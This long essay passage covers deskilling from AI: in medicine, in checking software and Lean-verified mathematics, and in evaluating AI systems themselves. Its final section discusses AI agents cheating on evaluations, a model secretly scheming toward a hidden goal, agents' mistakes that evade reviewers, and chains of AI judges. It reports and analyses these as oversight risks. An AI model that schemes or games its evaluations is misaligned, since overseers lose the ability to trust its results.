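A 2026 perspective article in *Nature Medicine* argues that these people are at greater risk. Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, one of its authors, described the argument to Cottingham for *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (2026). Never-skilling can happen in three ways. Students who get answers from AI may never develop clinical reasoning. They may also fail to learn when to trust the AI and when to check it. And they may stop monitoring their own thinking, so they don't notice when they are unsure.

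*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* draws on a finding from educational psychology called the expertise reversal effect. Guidance that helps a beginner can become useless or even get in the way once the learner has a mental framework for the problem. The same tool can therefore affect a student and a senior doctor very differently. But a doctor with thirty years' experience may be close to a beginner when treating a disease she has never seen. Never-skilling could therefore affect senior doctors too, in the rare cases where they most want help.

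Trainees are also a greater concern because they replace the experts. If experienced doctors perform a little worse without AI, the profession still has people who know how the work should be done and can teach it. But if new doctors never learn, there are fewer such people after every retirement, even if no individual doctor gets worse. After about forty years, the teachers and examiners would also be people who had trained with AI.

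The evidence for never-skilling is still thin. Developments Today, an online news site, reports that the perspective does not claim direct evidence of it in medical education and relies on learning theory and early signs from other fields. The nearest trial evidence comes from an experiment by Teng and co-authors, described in *AI as Teammate*. Medical students who got misleading AI explanations were less accurate than students who got no explanation, and the misled students' confidence stopped tracking whether they were right. The Hungarian magazine Life.hu gives the number of students as 111. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead beginners immediately, which is a different problem from never-skilling. To demonstrate never-skilling, researchers would have to train some students with AI and others without it, then test both groups unaided months or years later.

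But Cottingham also mentions a report that radiology residents made fewer errors after examining X-rays with AI. Laurah Turner, who directs AI education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told her that the existing studies differ too much in design and specialty to compare properly. Turner sees signs that students lose out when AI replaces their effort and may gain when it makes them think harder.

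Waiting for conclusive evidence is also risky, because many trainees already use these tools. In a survey cited in *AI as Teammate*, 85.5 percent of medical trainees reported using AI for clinical decisions, writing or research, while 97.1 percent had received no formal instruction in it. The paper also describes a second-year resident who struggled to explain the reasoning behind a flawless AI-written note, a problem that a supervisor would not have noticed from the note alone.

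### Which clinical skills to keep

In August 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of American doctors, published a framework titled *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*. Rather than listing skills doctors must keep, it names five lasting responsibilities: human connection, clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing technology, and preparing future doctors. Its stated aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today".

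Under the framework, doctors should keep enough independent expertise to exercise judgment and oversee AI. That is sensible, but the framework doesn't cover the harder question of which tasks build that expertise. If doctors learn judgment by taking histories and reading scans, a hospital that gives both tasks to AI may lose the judgment it meant to keep.

In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) sorted the concerns in 22 papers by the skill categories of PACES, a practical exam for trainee doctors in Britain. They found the main vulnerabilities in physical examination, differential diagnosis (working out which of several diseases a patient has), clinical judgment and communication with patients. But the 22 papers are interviews, reviews, essays and opinion pieces, so they record what doctors and scholars fear rather than measured losses. PACES also tests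 physicians at the bedside, so it is a poor guide to emergency procedures.

*AI as Teammate* takes a third approach and sorts tasks by what the learner already knows. AI may do a task for a learner who knows nothing about it, help with a task the learner is still mastering, or extend the abilities of someone who is already good at it. Learners should do a fourth group of "non-negotiable" tasks with a human expert. These are tasks that need relational, ethical or physical judgment, or where using AI would do too much harm to the learner's development.

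This approach allows for a task being safe to delegate at one stage of a career and harmful at another. But it relies on learners to sort the tasks themselves, moment by moment, and the paper's own evidence suggests they are bad at it. In one study of 157 first-year medical students, 95 to 98 percent overestimated how well they had examined a simulated patient or taken a history. A supervisor would probably have to do much of the sorting.

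The table compares these proposals across six kinds of skill. It also draws on *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on students who let AI interpret X-rays and plan treatment before trying to do so themselves. The last column is a judgment based on the four criteria, and doctors could reasonably disagree with it.

| Skill | Support in the proposals | What doctors should be able to do unaided |
|---|---|---|
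| History-taking | AMA counts communication and trust as lasting responsibilities | Get a reliable account from a patient, since a wrong one misleads the AI too |
| Physical examination | Natali and colleagues find it vulnerable | Recognize a seriously ill patient, and confirm findings that change treatment |
| Image reading | *AI In Dental Education* warns against learning it only through AI | Spot urgent problems; specialists should be able to read the whole image |
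| Diagnostic reasoning | All of them stress it in some form | Work through common and dangerous conditions and explain the conclusion |
| Emergency procedures | None of them puts these at the center | Keep a patient alive until help arrives |
| Judging an AI's advice | AMA and the Nature Medicine perspective both call for it | Detect the errors most likely to harm patients in their own specialty |

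Doctors have good reason to keep the skill of taking a patient's history, even though it involves little technology. An AI that reads every scan correctly can still reach the wrong diagnosis if nobody found out that the patient had stopped taking her medicine. AI could learn to ask about this, and some patients might answer it more frankly than they would a doctor. But someone would still have to notice when a frightened or confused patient gave an unreliable answer.

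Image reading is the easiest skill to give up in part. A family doctor who can't find a faint tumor on a scan can send the scan to a specialist, and many already do. The specialist can only send it to another specialist or another AI.

### Airway management and polyp detection

Emergency airway management means keeping air flowing into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe properly. A doctor might hold a mask over the patient's face, put a tube down the throat or, as a last resort, cut an opening in the neck. This skill fares differently from polyp detection on the four criteria.

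| Criterion | Emergency airway management | Polyp detection |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Brain damage or death can follow within minutes | A missed growth usually takes years to become dangerous |
| Redundancy | Several techniques, but all need a trained person in the room | Another doctor, a repeat examination or a stool test |
| Substitutability | No machine can yet do the whole job alone | AI can mark polyps, but a doctor still has to guide the camera |
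| Relearning time | Far longer than the patient can wait | Perhaps weeks for a rusty expert, but much longer for a beginner |

Airway management has to stay in human hands for now, and people with the skill must be close to the patient. When someone has stopped breathing, a better AI diagnosis of the cause doesn't help if nobody present can open the airway, and neither does a skilled team in another city. For the same reason, one airway technique can back up another only if the staff on duty know both.

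A hospital can interrupt polyp detection for much longer than emergency airway care. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program for most of 2022. Some cancers may have gone unnoticed as a result, but a government could not have suspended emergency airway care for even a day. If the AI fails in the middle of a colonoscopy, the doctor can continue at a somewhat lower detection rate or ask the patient to come back.

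The Norwegian results suggest that experienced doctors need little or no retraining after they give up AI, but beginners need far more training. Pedersen and colleagues cite research that put the experience needed for adequate detection at 325 colonoscopies in male patients and 539 in female patients. At ten examinations a week, 539 would take about a year. A clinic that lost its AI could therefore recover fairly quickly only if its doctors had already learned to work without it.

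Doctors' ability to find polyps matters more as a check on the AI than as the fallback considered so far. If the AI starts missing a certain kind of flat polyp, laboratory tests won't reveal the error, because a laboratory examines only the tissue doctors remove. A doctor who looks only where the software draws a box won't find the missed polyps either. The clinic might not learn of the problem until years later, when patients develop cancer. Some doctors therefore need to be able to search the bowel without the AI's prompts, even if it never goes offline.

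Airway management is the more critical of the two skills, but it is probably less likely to be lost for now, because anesthetists practice it regularly during ordinary operations and AI has not taken over that work. Polyp detection is less urgent, but AI already does part of it every day. A hospital with limited money for training should consider both how much a skill matters and how fast its staff are losing the chance to use it.

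### The surgeon who worried about open operations

The best argument for letting doctors lose some skills comes from surgery. Nabil Chehade told Tanner that he had feared younger surgeons would be unable to open an abdomen in an emergency, but that he worried less once keyhole and robotic methods could deal with many complications.

By the four criteria, open surgery had become more substitutable, because keyhole surgery could often do the rescue work that once required it. A training program designed before that change would have spent years teaching a skill that many graduates rarely needed. Medical schools could make the same mistake by continuing to teach every task that AI can now do.

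But the younger surgeons replaced one human skill with another. They learned to stop bleeding and repair tissue through small openings, and when something went wrong, a person who understood the anatomy was still in control. A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis doesn't necessarily learn a new way to reach it. A closer comparison would be a robot that did the whole operation while the surgeon watched, and Chehade's recollection is not evidence that surgeons could safely lose their skills in that case.

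The claim also covers only "many" complications, not all. Some patients may still need an open operation, and surgeons may have to switch to one if the robot breaks down. A hospital could decide that a few surgeons are enough for these cases, but it would need to know how often such cases occur and how quickly one of those surgeons could reach the operating room. Chehade gives no figures for either.

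*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an editorial in npj Digital Medicine, compares AI to calculators, which people in the 1960s feared would destroy children's mathematical skills. Those fears proved unfounded, but that depended on schools continuing to teach the basics as they adapted. The editorial also cites concerns that AI is different because it is moving into judgment and interpretation.

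### Practice without AI, and other measures

Most proposals for medical schools put unaided work first. Liu's team wants students to show that they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool. They would then practice finding and correcting the AI's errors before using it with patients under supervision. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which applies lessons from aviation, likewise suggests restricting AI until trainees have basic competence and testing their skills regularly afterwards. The commentary *AI In Dental Education* argues that if students can pass only when AI is available, the program itself may be producing dentists who never learned the work.

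Teachers have also suggested ways to practice judging AI. Under one proposal reported by BMJ Group, trainees would work through cases in which some of the AI's answers are deliberately wrong. They would accept, change or reject each answer and defend the decision with evidence from primary sources. In DEFT-AI, a supervision method described by Medical Brief, a supervisor and trainee go through the diagnosis, the evidence for it, feedback and teaching, and end with a recommendation on how to use AI.

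There are far more proposals than results. *AI as Teammate* cites simulations in which a tool for comparing confidence with performance improved beginners' reasoning. Team discussion of the case also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but did not close it. Those exercises tested how well students knew their own limits, not how well they kept their skills while using AI. At Cincinnati, Turner has built an AI coach that leads students through a reflective assignment instead of writing it for them, and in July 2026 she was still reviewing the results.

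Doctors who think through a case before consulting the AI may give up little accuracy. Life.hu describes an American trial in which 70 doctors worked through written cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent on average, those who used it as a second opinion scored 82, and those who used conventional sources scored 75. If those figures hold up elsewhere, a teaching hospital could require trainees to commit to a diagnosis before consulting the AI and still keep most of the benefit.

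AI-free days are harder to assess. The Polish doctors had them throughout the second period, and their unassisted detection rate was still lower than before. If AI caused that drop, doing half the examinations without AI was not enough to prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback on what they missed. A second doctor could review recordings of some unassisted examinations and point out any polyps their colleagues missed.

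AI-free days are still useful for measurement. A clinic that switches its software on and off by date, as the Polish trial did, can compare detection rates on the two kinds of day. If unassisted detection falls while assisted detection holds steady, the doctors may be losing skill or attention. If assisted detection falls towards the unassisted rate, the software may be getting worse. One clinic would need many months of examinations to tell a real change from chance, but a national registry like Norway's could pool figures from many clinics. Budzyń and colleagues call for a stricter test, a randomized trial in which doctors alternate between periods with and without AI. Such a trial could help separate the software's effect from a change in the patients.

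## Software and mathematics: does checking work require the skill to do it?

To check whether colonoscopy software has missed a polyp, a doctor has to search the bowel herself, so checking takes the same skill as doing the work. Checking a finished Sudoku takes almost no skill, however hard it was to solve. If most work is like Sudoku, people can stop practicing many skills and still judge what AI produces. Software and mathematics are useful test cases because AI now does much of the work in both fields, and both have automatic checking tools.

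### The case that checking is easier

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that many tasks are far easier to verify than to solve. A team of engineers might need years to build a site like Instagram, but almost anybody can quickly tell whether it works.

Some bugs don't show on the screen, but a second AI can help people look for them. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike says people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but he expects them to do much better if another model points to a possible bug and they only have to judge whether it is real.

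### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that checking work is usually hard. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he contrasts this view with that of Paul Christiano, who also works on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. In Wentworth's account, Christiano expects people to delegate much of the work on this problem to AI because they can check the results.

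Wentworth uses the objects in his own house as evidence. He believes that if he picked one at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find faults that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought it because he didn't know what to look for. Other buyers don't notice them either, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to have the same trouble, since they don't fully understand what they want.

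One example in the discussion under his post is a client who receives a large piece of code from a contractor and wants to know that it does what he needs and has no security holes. Tools can prove this, but the client must first write down exactly what he wants, which can take as much work as writing the code.

Another commenter points out that people who produce work can stay within the part of a subject they understand, while a checker has to handle whatever they are given. In an extreme case from computer science, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

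There are good replies to Wentworth. Shoppers miss hidden faults in refrigerators, but hardly any of them could build a better one. They also have limited time and don't need the best possible refrigerator. Checkers can choose tasks whose results are easy to verify, and they can reject anything they can't follow or ask for a simpler version. The danger is then that a checker feels sure and is wrong, which one commenter thinks is rare if the checker is good.

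These replies are convincing for refrigerators, because an undetected fault does limited damage. They are less convincing when one missed fault could cause a disaster, or when the producer is trying to hide something. The last reply also assumes a good reviewer, and it is unclear whether someone can become one without having done the work. Leike's suggestion has a similar gap, because a person may be able to judge every bug on a list without knowing whether the list is complete.

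### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small core program, called the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and the theorems it has already checked. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails, so nobody has to trust the author. The kernel can be far simpler than the system that found the proof because it only has to check the steps.

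An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", and Lean will accept the rest with a warning. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs of ten results OpenAI released in August 2026 contained no such gaps.

However, Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose somebody wants to prove a theorem about prime numbers but accidentally writes a version that applies only to even primes greater than 2. No such numbers exist, so Lean would accept a proof of any claim about them. Ordinary symbols can also have unexpected meanings. In Lean, 3 minus 5 equals 0 when the numbers are counting numbers. A reader has to know both Lean and the subject to catch such problems, but doesn't need to be able to find the proof.

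This reading is easiest for famous problems, because their statements are often short and many people have studied them. The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the commentator Thezvi, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude have found a proof and that the Lean community has verified it. If this account is right, people can be confident that the hypothesis is true long before many of them understand why.

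### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, most of them the work of an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 percent. About 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

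OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean would catch a sign error like this if somebody formalized the argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries about the proofs that weren't verified in Lean, and thinks some of them will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

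A correct Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is right, because the two may contain different arguments. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, with both a written paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

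Lean also can't check whether a result is new. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, researchers found that other people had already proved some of the results in the October release. OpenAI had made a similar mistake a year earlier. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how staff claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature.

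Deciding whether a result matters also takes knowledge of the field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory, his own subject. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

### Who can check a proof without Lean?

When no formal proof exists, people have to read the argument. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says that a senior colleague tried to read a manuscript about one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. When she asked a ChatGPT model about one of the high-profile results, the reply described it as "a serious hallucination". That reply might be wrong, and someone who couldn't follow the proof couldn't tell which AI was right.

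One of the best-examined results is a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. One manuscript claims that none have a real part greater than 7/8, and another makes the weaker claim that none exceed 11/12. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) says that human experts have worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

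Alexander Dunn, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, said in October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that the proof uses techniques Dunn had helped develop, and that people had edited the manuscript to make it easier to read. So one of the people best able to check the argument had done closely related research. This is only one case, but it suggests that checking an unformalized proof takes much of the skill needed to produce one.

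AI may reduce the need for such readers by translating more proofs into Lean. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reports that this is already changing mathematics. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. If AI also writes the formal statement, people still have to check it and its definitions. That may mean reading a few pages instead of hundreds, so a modest number of mathematicians who read Lean well could check a great deal.

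### Science has no equivalent of Lean

Logic alone can't confirm most scientific claims, because they depend on what happened in the world. The discussion under Wentworth's post gives the example of a biology paper claiming that a certain protein influences inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data, but one paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether its result is right.

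Software could rerun the calculations in an experimental paper, but the calculations wouldn't show whether someone had contaminated the samples or mislabeled the mice. The usual remedy is to repeat the experiment or test another prediction of the claim. Someone then has to prepare samples, notice when equipment is malfunctioning, and know which shortcuts spoil a result. Robots may eventually do this work, but people who wanted an independent check would still need a laboratory they could run and understand themselves. Keeping people who can do the work is therefore more important in experimental science than in mathematics.

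Checking work also requires enough qualified people. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, grew by just under a third. That left an average of 14.1 submissions for each listed area chair, compared with 11.6 the year before. If AI writes papers much faster than people can repeat experiments, scientists will have to leave most claims unchecked or trust AI to choose which ones to test.

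### Understanding a field without practicing it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that people can understand a field well without being able to do its work. They call this interactional expertise, because people acquire it by talking with specialists. Collins spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, but he did not do the physics himself.

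Collins and Evans tested the idea with imitation games, in which judges try to tell a real member of a group from someone pretending to be one. In an experiment published in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions in writing. Nine researchers in the field compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't decide, and two thought Collins was the physicist. Color-blind people also did well at passing for people with normal color vision, presumably because they had heard others talk about color all their lives. People without perfect pitch, who hadn't spent their lives hearing others talk about it, were much worse at pretending to have it.

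These experiments suggest that a journal editor or regulator might ask good questions and follow the answers without being a practicing scientist. But the judges were testing conversation, and someone can give convincing answers about known physics without being able to find a mistake in a new calculation. Collins also learned from working physicists. If AI took over a field and the last practitioners retired, newcomers would have to learn to talk about it from AI or from old records, and they might fluently repeat the AI's mistakes.

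### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of new code at Google is AI-generated and approved by an engineer. The share was about half in late 2025. Whether that approval means much depends on the skills the engineers still have.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin report a trial in which 52 developers worked with a programming library that was new to them, some with access to an AI assistant and others without. On a quiz afterwards, the AI users averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others. Singh and colleagues note that the AI users also gained little speed and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided, the skills a reviewer needs.

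The trial is evidence about learning. The developers had no skill with this library to lose, and Shen and Tamkin didn't follow them for years to see whether older skills faded. A developer who learned less that day could catch up later. Results varied with how people used the assistant, so the harm may come from letting AI do the thinking rather than from having it available.

Rohde describes some evidence from a 2025 trial by METR, in which experienced developers reviewed AI's code while working on large open-source projects they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and often had to make major changes to the code. Among other things, the AI missed requirements for keeping new code compatible with older versions. The developers knew these requirements from working on the projects, but a newcomer might have run the code, seen it work and approved it.

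They were worse at judging their own speed. They believed AI had made them faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower. AI coding tools have improved a great deal since, so neither figure is a good guide to current performance. Better tools would leave reviewers fewer errors to find, but the remaining errors might be harder to spot.

### How a better checker can leave worse reviewers

Automated checkers can find many errors in code before a person looks at it. Gan and Gan's model, introduced earlier, shows how a better checker can leave an organization with weaker reviewers. The model treats checking as a matter of telling a signal from noise. A reviewer sees imperfect evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error, and better evidence separates good work from bad more clearly. A number called d′ ("d-prime") measures this separation, and its square is the sum of three contributions:

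d′² = untrained ability + staff skill + the checker's contribution

In the example, an untrained reviewer's ability to tell good work from bad, measured as d′, is 0.25. The false-alarm rate, the share of good work that reviewers wrongly reject, is fixed at 5 percent. Each value of d′ then gives a detection rate, the share of bad work that reviewers catch, and the organization chooses how much practice and training to pay for.

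| Checker | Its contribution | Staff skill after a long period of normal use | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Medium | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Strong | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% |

With the strong checker, the total is 16.73 when everything works and 0.73 when the checker fails. People untrained in the task would detect 12.6 percent of errors, so when the checker fails, the staff are not much better than beginners.

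These hypothetical figures depend on several assumptions. Skill fades by 15 percent per period unless people practice or train. The checker is completely unavailable a fifth of the time, usually for several periods in a row. Errors are equally common whether or not it is working, and nobody times them to coincide with an outage. The organization bears the full cost of the errors it misses.

The staff's skill must also be useful when the checker works. Singh and colleagues assume instead that skill matters for production only when the AI fails. In their model, an employer gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn. If workers can easily change jobs, the employer may give more practice to the most skilled, because they value jobs that build their skills.

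The better checker is still worth buying in Gan and Gan's example. Over a long history that includes failures, the organization with the strong checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0 percent. During failures, the organization with the strong checker does worse, missing 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. Requiring it to keep enough skill to detect at least half of all errors at any time would raise its costs by about 15 percent. Its combined cost of upkeep and expected harm would still be less than half that of the organization with the weak checker. So in this example, the organization can keep both the better tool and a reasonable level of skill, but minimizing expected costs alone won't lead it to do so.

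### Measuring unaided skill

An organization can find out how much skill its reviewers have by taking the checker away for a test. Gan and Gan propose giving them new cases, some containing known errors and others verified as clean. Testers can plant the errors if natural ones are too rare. They then calculate:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of clean cases wrongly rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 5 percent becomes about −1.645. False alarms matter because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

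Suppose the reviewers catch half the errors and wrongly reject 5 percent of the clean cases. Their d′ is 1.645, which squares to 2.71. Subtracting the 0.25 that untrained people would score leaves a skill of 2.46, the value for the medium checker in the table. To catch 90 percent of errors unaided at the same false-alarm rate, they would need a skill of 8.31, more than three times as much. An organization could use that figure as the required capability in the reserve calculation described earlier.

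Testing the reviewers again with the checker shows how much it improves their performance. If the improvement is much smaller than the checker's own score, the reviewers may be relying on it too heavily or ignoring some of its evidence. Testers can also periodically run the checker alone on recent work. A falling score would reveal a failure that might otherwise go unnoticed, since programmers can keep producing working code even when a scanner has failed to analyze it.

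The test needs many cases, because in this example even 100 faulty and 100 clean ones leave too much uncertainty to detect one period's loss of skill. The test also measures only the kinds of error somebody thought to include. If Wentworth is right that people often don't know what to look for, it will miss some of the most important gaps. Testers could reduce this problem by taking cases from real failures elsewhere, especially ones that surprised experts.

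### Which tasks need checkers who can do the work?

The answer depends on what the checker has to find. The table gives a judgment for six types of task, assuming the producer isn't deliberately hiding faults.

| Task | Does checking require the skill to do it? | Ability worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| A puzzle, or a Lean proof of an agreed statement | No | Reading the rules or the formal statement |
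| Software features that users can see | Mostly not | Saying what the software should do and testing unusual cases |
| Security and compatibility with older software | Largely | Writing and debugging similar systems |
| A new proof without a formal version | Largely | Doing research in the same area |
| An experimental result | Yes, for an independent test | Running the experiment |
| Whether a result is new or important | Not always | Knowing the field well, through practice or long contact with practitioners |

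Programmers can make some tasks easier to check. If they write down exactly which inputs a program must reject, a machine can check that part, and fewer people need to inspect the code. But someone has to know what belongs on the list. The METR developers knew about compatibility because they had maintained their projects, and a programmer who had only approved AI's code might not think to include it. A company that automates most of its checking should therefore have the people who write its specifications build and repair some software themselves.

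## Evaluating AI systems: can the judgment be left to AI?

People who evaluate an AI system have to define good work before they can check for it. Companies use the results of these evaluations to decide whether to release a powerful model, and customers use them to decide how far to trust it. If evaluators lost their skill, many people could trust AI too much without knowing it.

### What an evaluation involves

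Evaluators first choose what to measure. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that an AI agent that gets 70 percent of its tasks right could be one of two very different agents. One succeeds every time on 70 percent of the tasks, so a business can safely give it those. The other might fail at any task, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. The benchmarks his team examined, each a set of tasks with a scoring rule, did not distinguish between the two. When the team measured reliability separately, they found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy had risen sharply.

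Evaluators then build the tasks and make sure the AI doesn't cheat on them, for example by finding hidden answers. They interpret the scores, which may be a poor guide to how the system behaves outside the test. Finally, somebody decides whether the system is safe to use, and for what.

AI already does part of the evaluation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude models to look for cheating by other AI agents. They also used Petri, an automated tool that tests a model by acting out situations designed to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. AI judges tend to favor models that resemble them, so that figure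 could be too high.

People still choose most of the targets and decide which models to release.

### Why trust the judge?

As with the panel of models described earlier, asking another AI doesn't settle whether people should trust an AI judge. They need some reason to trust it other than an AI's opinion.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research to show that the next generation is safe. It argues that the result could be a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can't safely put an advanced AI in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and must judge how much these reveal. They must also combine many results that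 may share a flaw.

A made-up example shows how much a shared flaw can matter. Suppose people think there is an even chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it is secretly pursuing a hidden goal. Ten studies then each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000. If all ten rest on the same assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one, the chance is still 1 in 3.

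Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find than people's. Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but an error in evaluating an AI system might go unnoticed until after a company has released a dangerous model.

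People would not necessarily judge better. Bowkis and colleagues say that human judgment is systematically flawed on the same tasks, and they want researchers to find ways to train AI to do them reliably. Their argument supports having some check on AI judges other than another AI's opinion, but that check need not involve a person at every step.

A trusted older model could supply part of that check. People have had longer to watch it, and it may be less capable of deceiving them. But it might not understand what a stronger model is doing. And if each generation of models assesses the next, people still have to establish that the first is trustworthy. If each assessment had a 2 percent chance of hiding a serious error, a chain of ten would contain at least one such error about 18 percent of the time.

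Formal checks avoid this problem where they apply. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) asks AI systems to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean, so nobody has to trust an AI grader. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent. But Bloom, a mathematician, still had to choose those 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Nobody knows how to write "this model is safe" in a form Lean could check, either.

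People can also compare an AI judge's predictions with what happens. This works well when mistakes are frequent and do little damage, as when a judge predicts which software changes will cause crashes, but badly for catastrophes, because people can't wait for one to find out whether the judge was right. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished research projects whose results are too recent to be in the agents' training data. A good record on these tests would be some reason to trust a judge on similar questions, but somebody would have to decide which questions are similar.

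### Who found the faulty tests?

A faulty benchmark can make a model look better or worse than it is. In 2026, audits found serious faults in three widely used benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath. In the two SWE-bench benchmarks, a model has to change real software, and hidden tests check whether the change works. FrontierMath, from the research organization Epoch AI, consists of several hundred difficult mathematics problems.

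| Benchmark | Who looked for faults in 2026 | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems | At least six engineers per problem, with another team rechecking | Faults in 59.4 percent of 138 problems |
| SWE-bench Pro, 731 public tasks | AI agents supervised by a researcher, and separately five engineers per task | 200 broken tasks by the agents' route, 249 by the engineers |
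| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review, followed by human review | 135 problems to correct and 12 to remove |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark done mostly by engineers. They reviewed problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found that many of the tests rejected correct solutions. One test required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. To recognize this as unfair, a reviewer has to know what other solutions a competent programmer might write. Three experts had already reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, yet the audit implies that at least 16 percent of the 500 problems were faulty. Epoch AI had estimated 5 to 10 percent.

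AI was more useful for finding out whether models had seen the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per problem, and GPT-5 got them to reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. People then reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The agents and the engineers examined 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. They differed most over tests that let incomplete work pass. This was the engineers' most common choice of fault for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. The engineers may have been too strict, but if they were right, the agents more often missed the kind of fault that makes AI look better than it is. Neither group examined the other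 445 tasks, so any faults the filter missed could have gone unnoticed.

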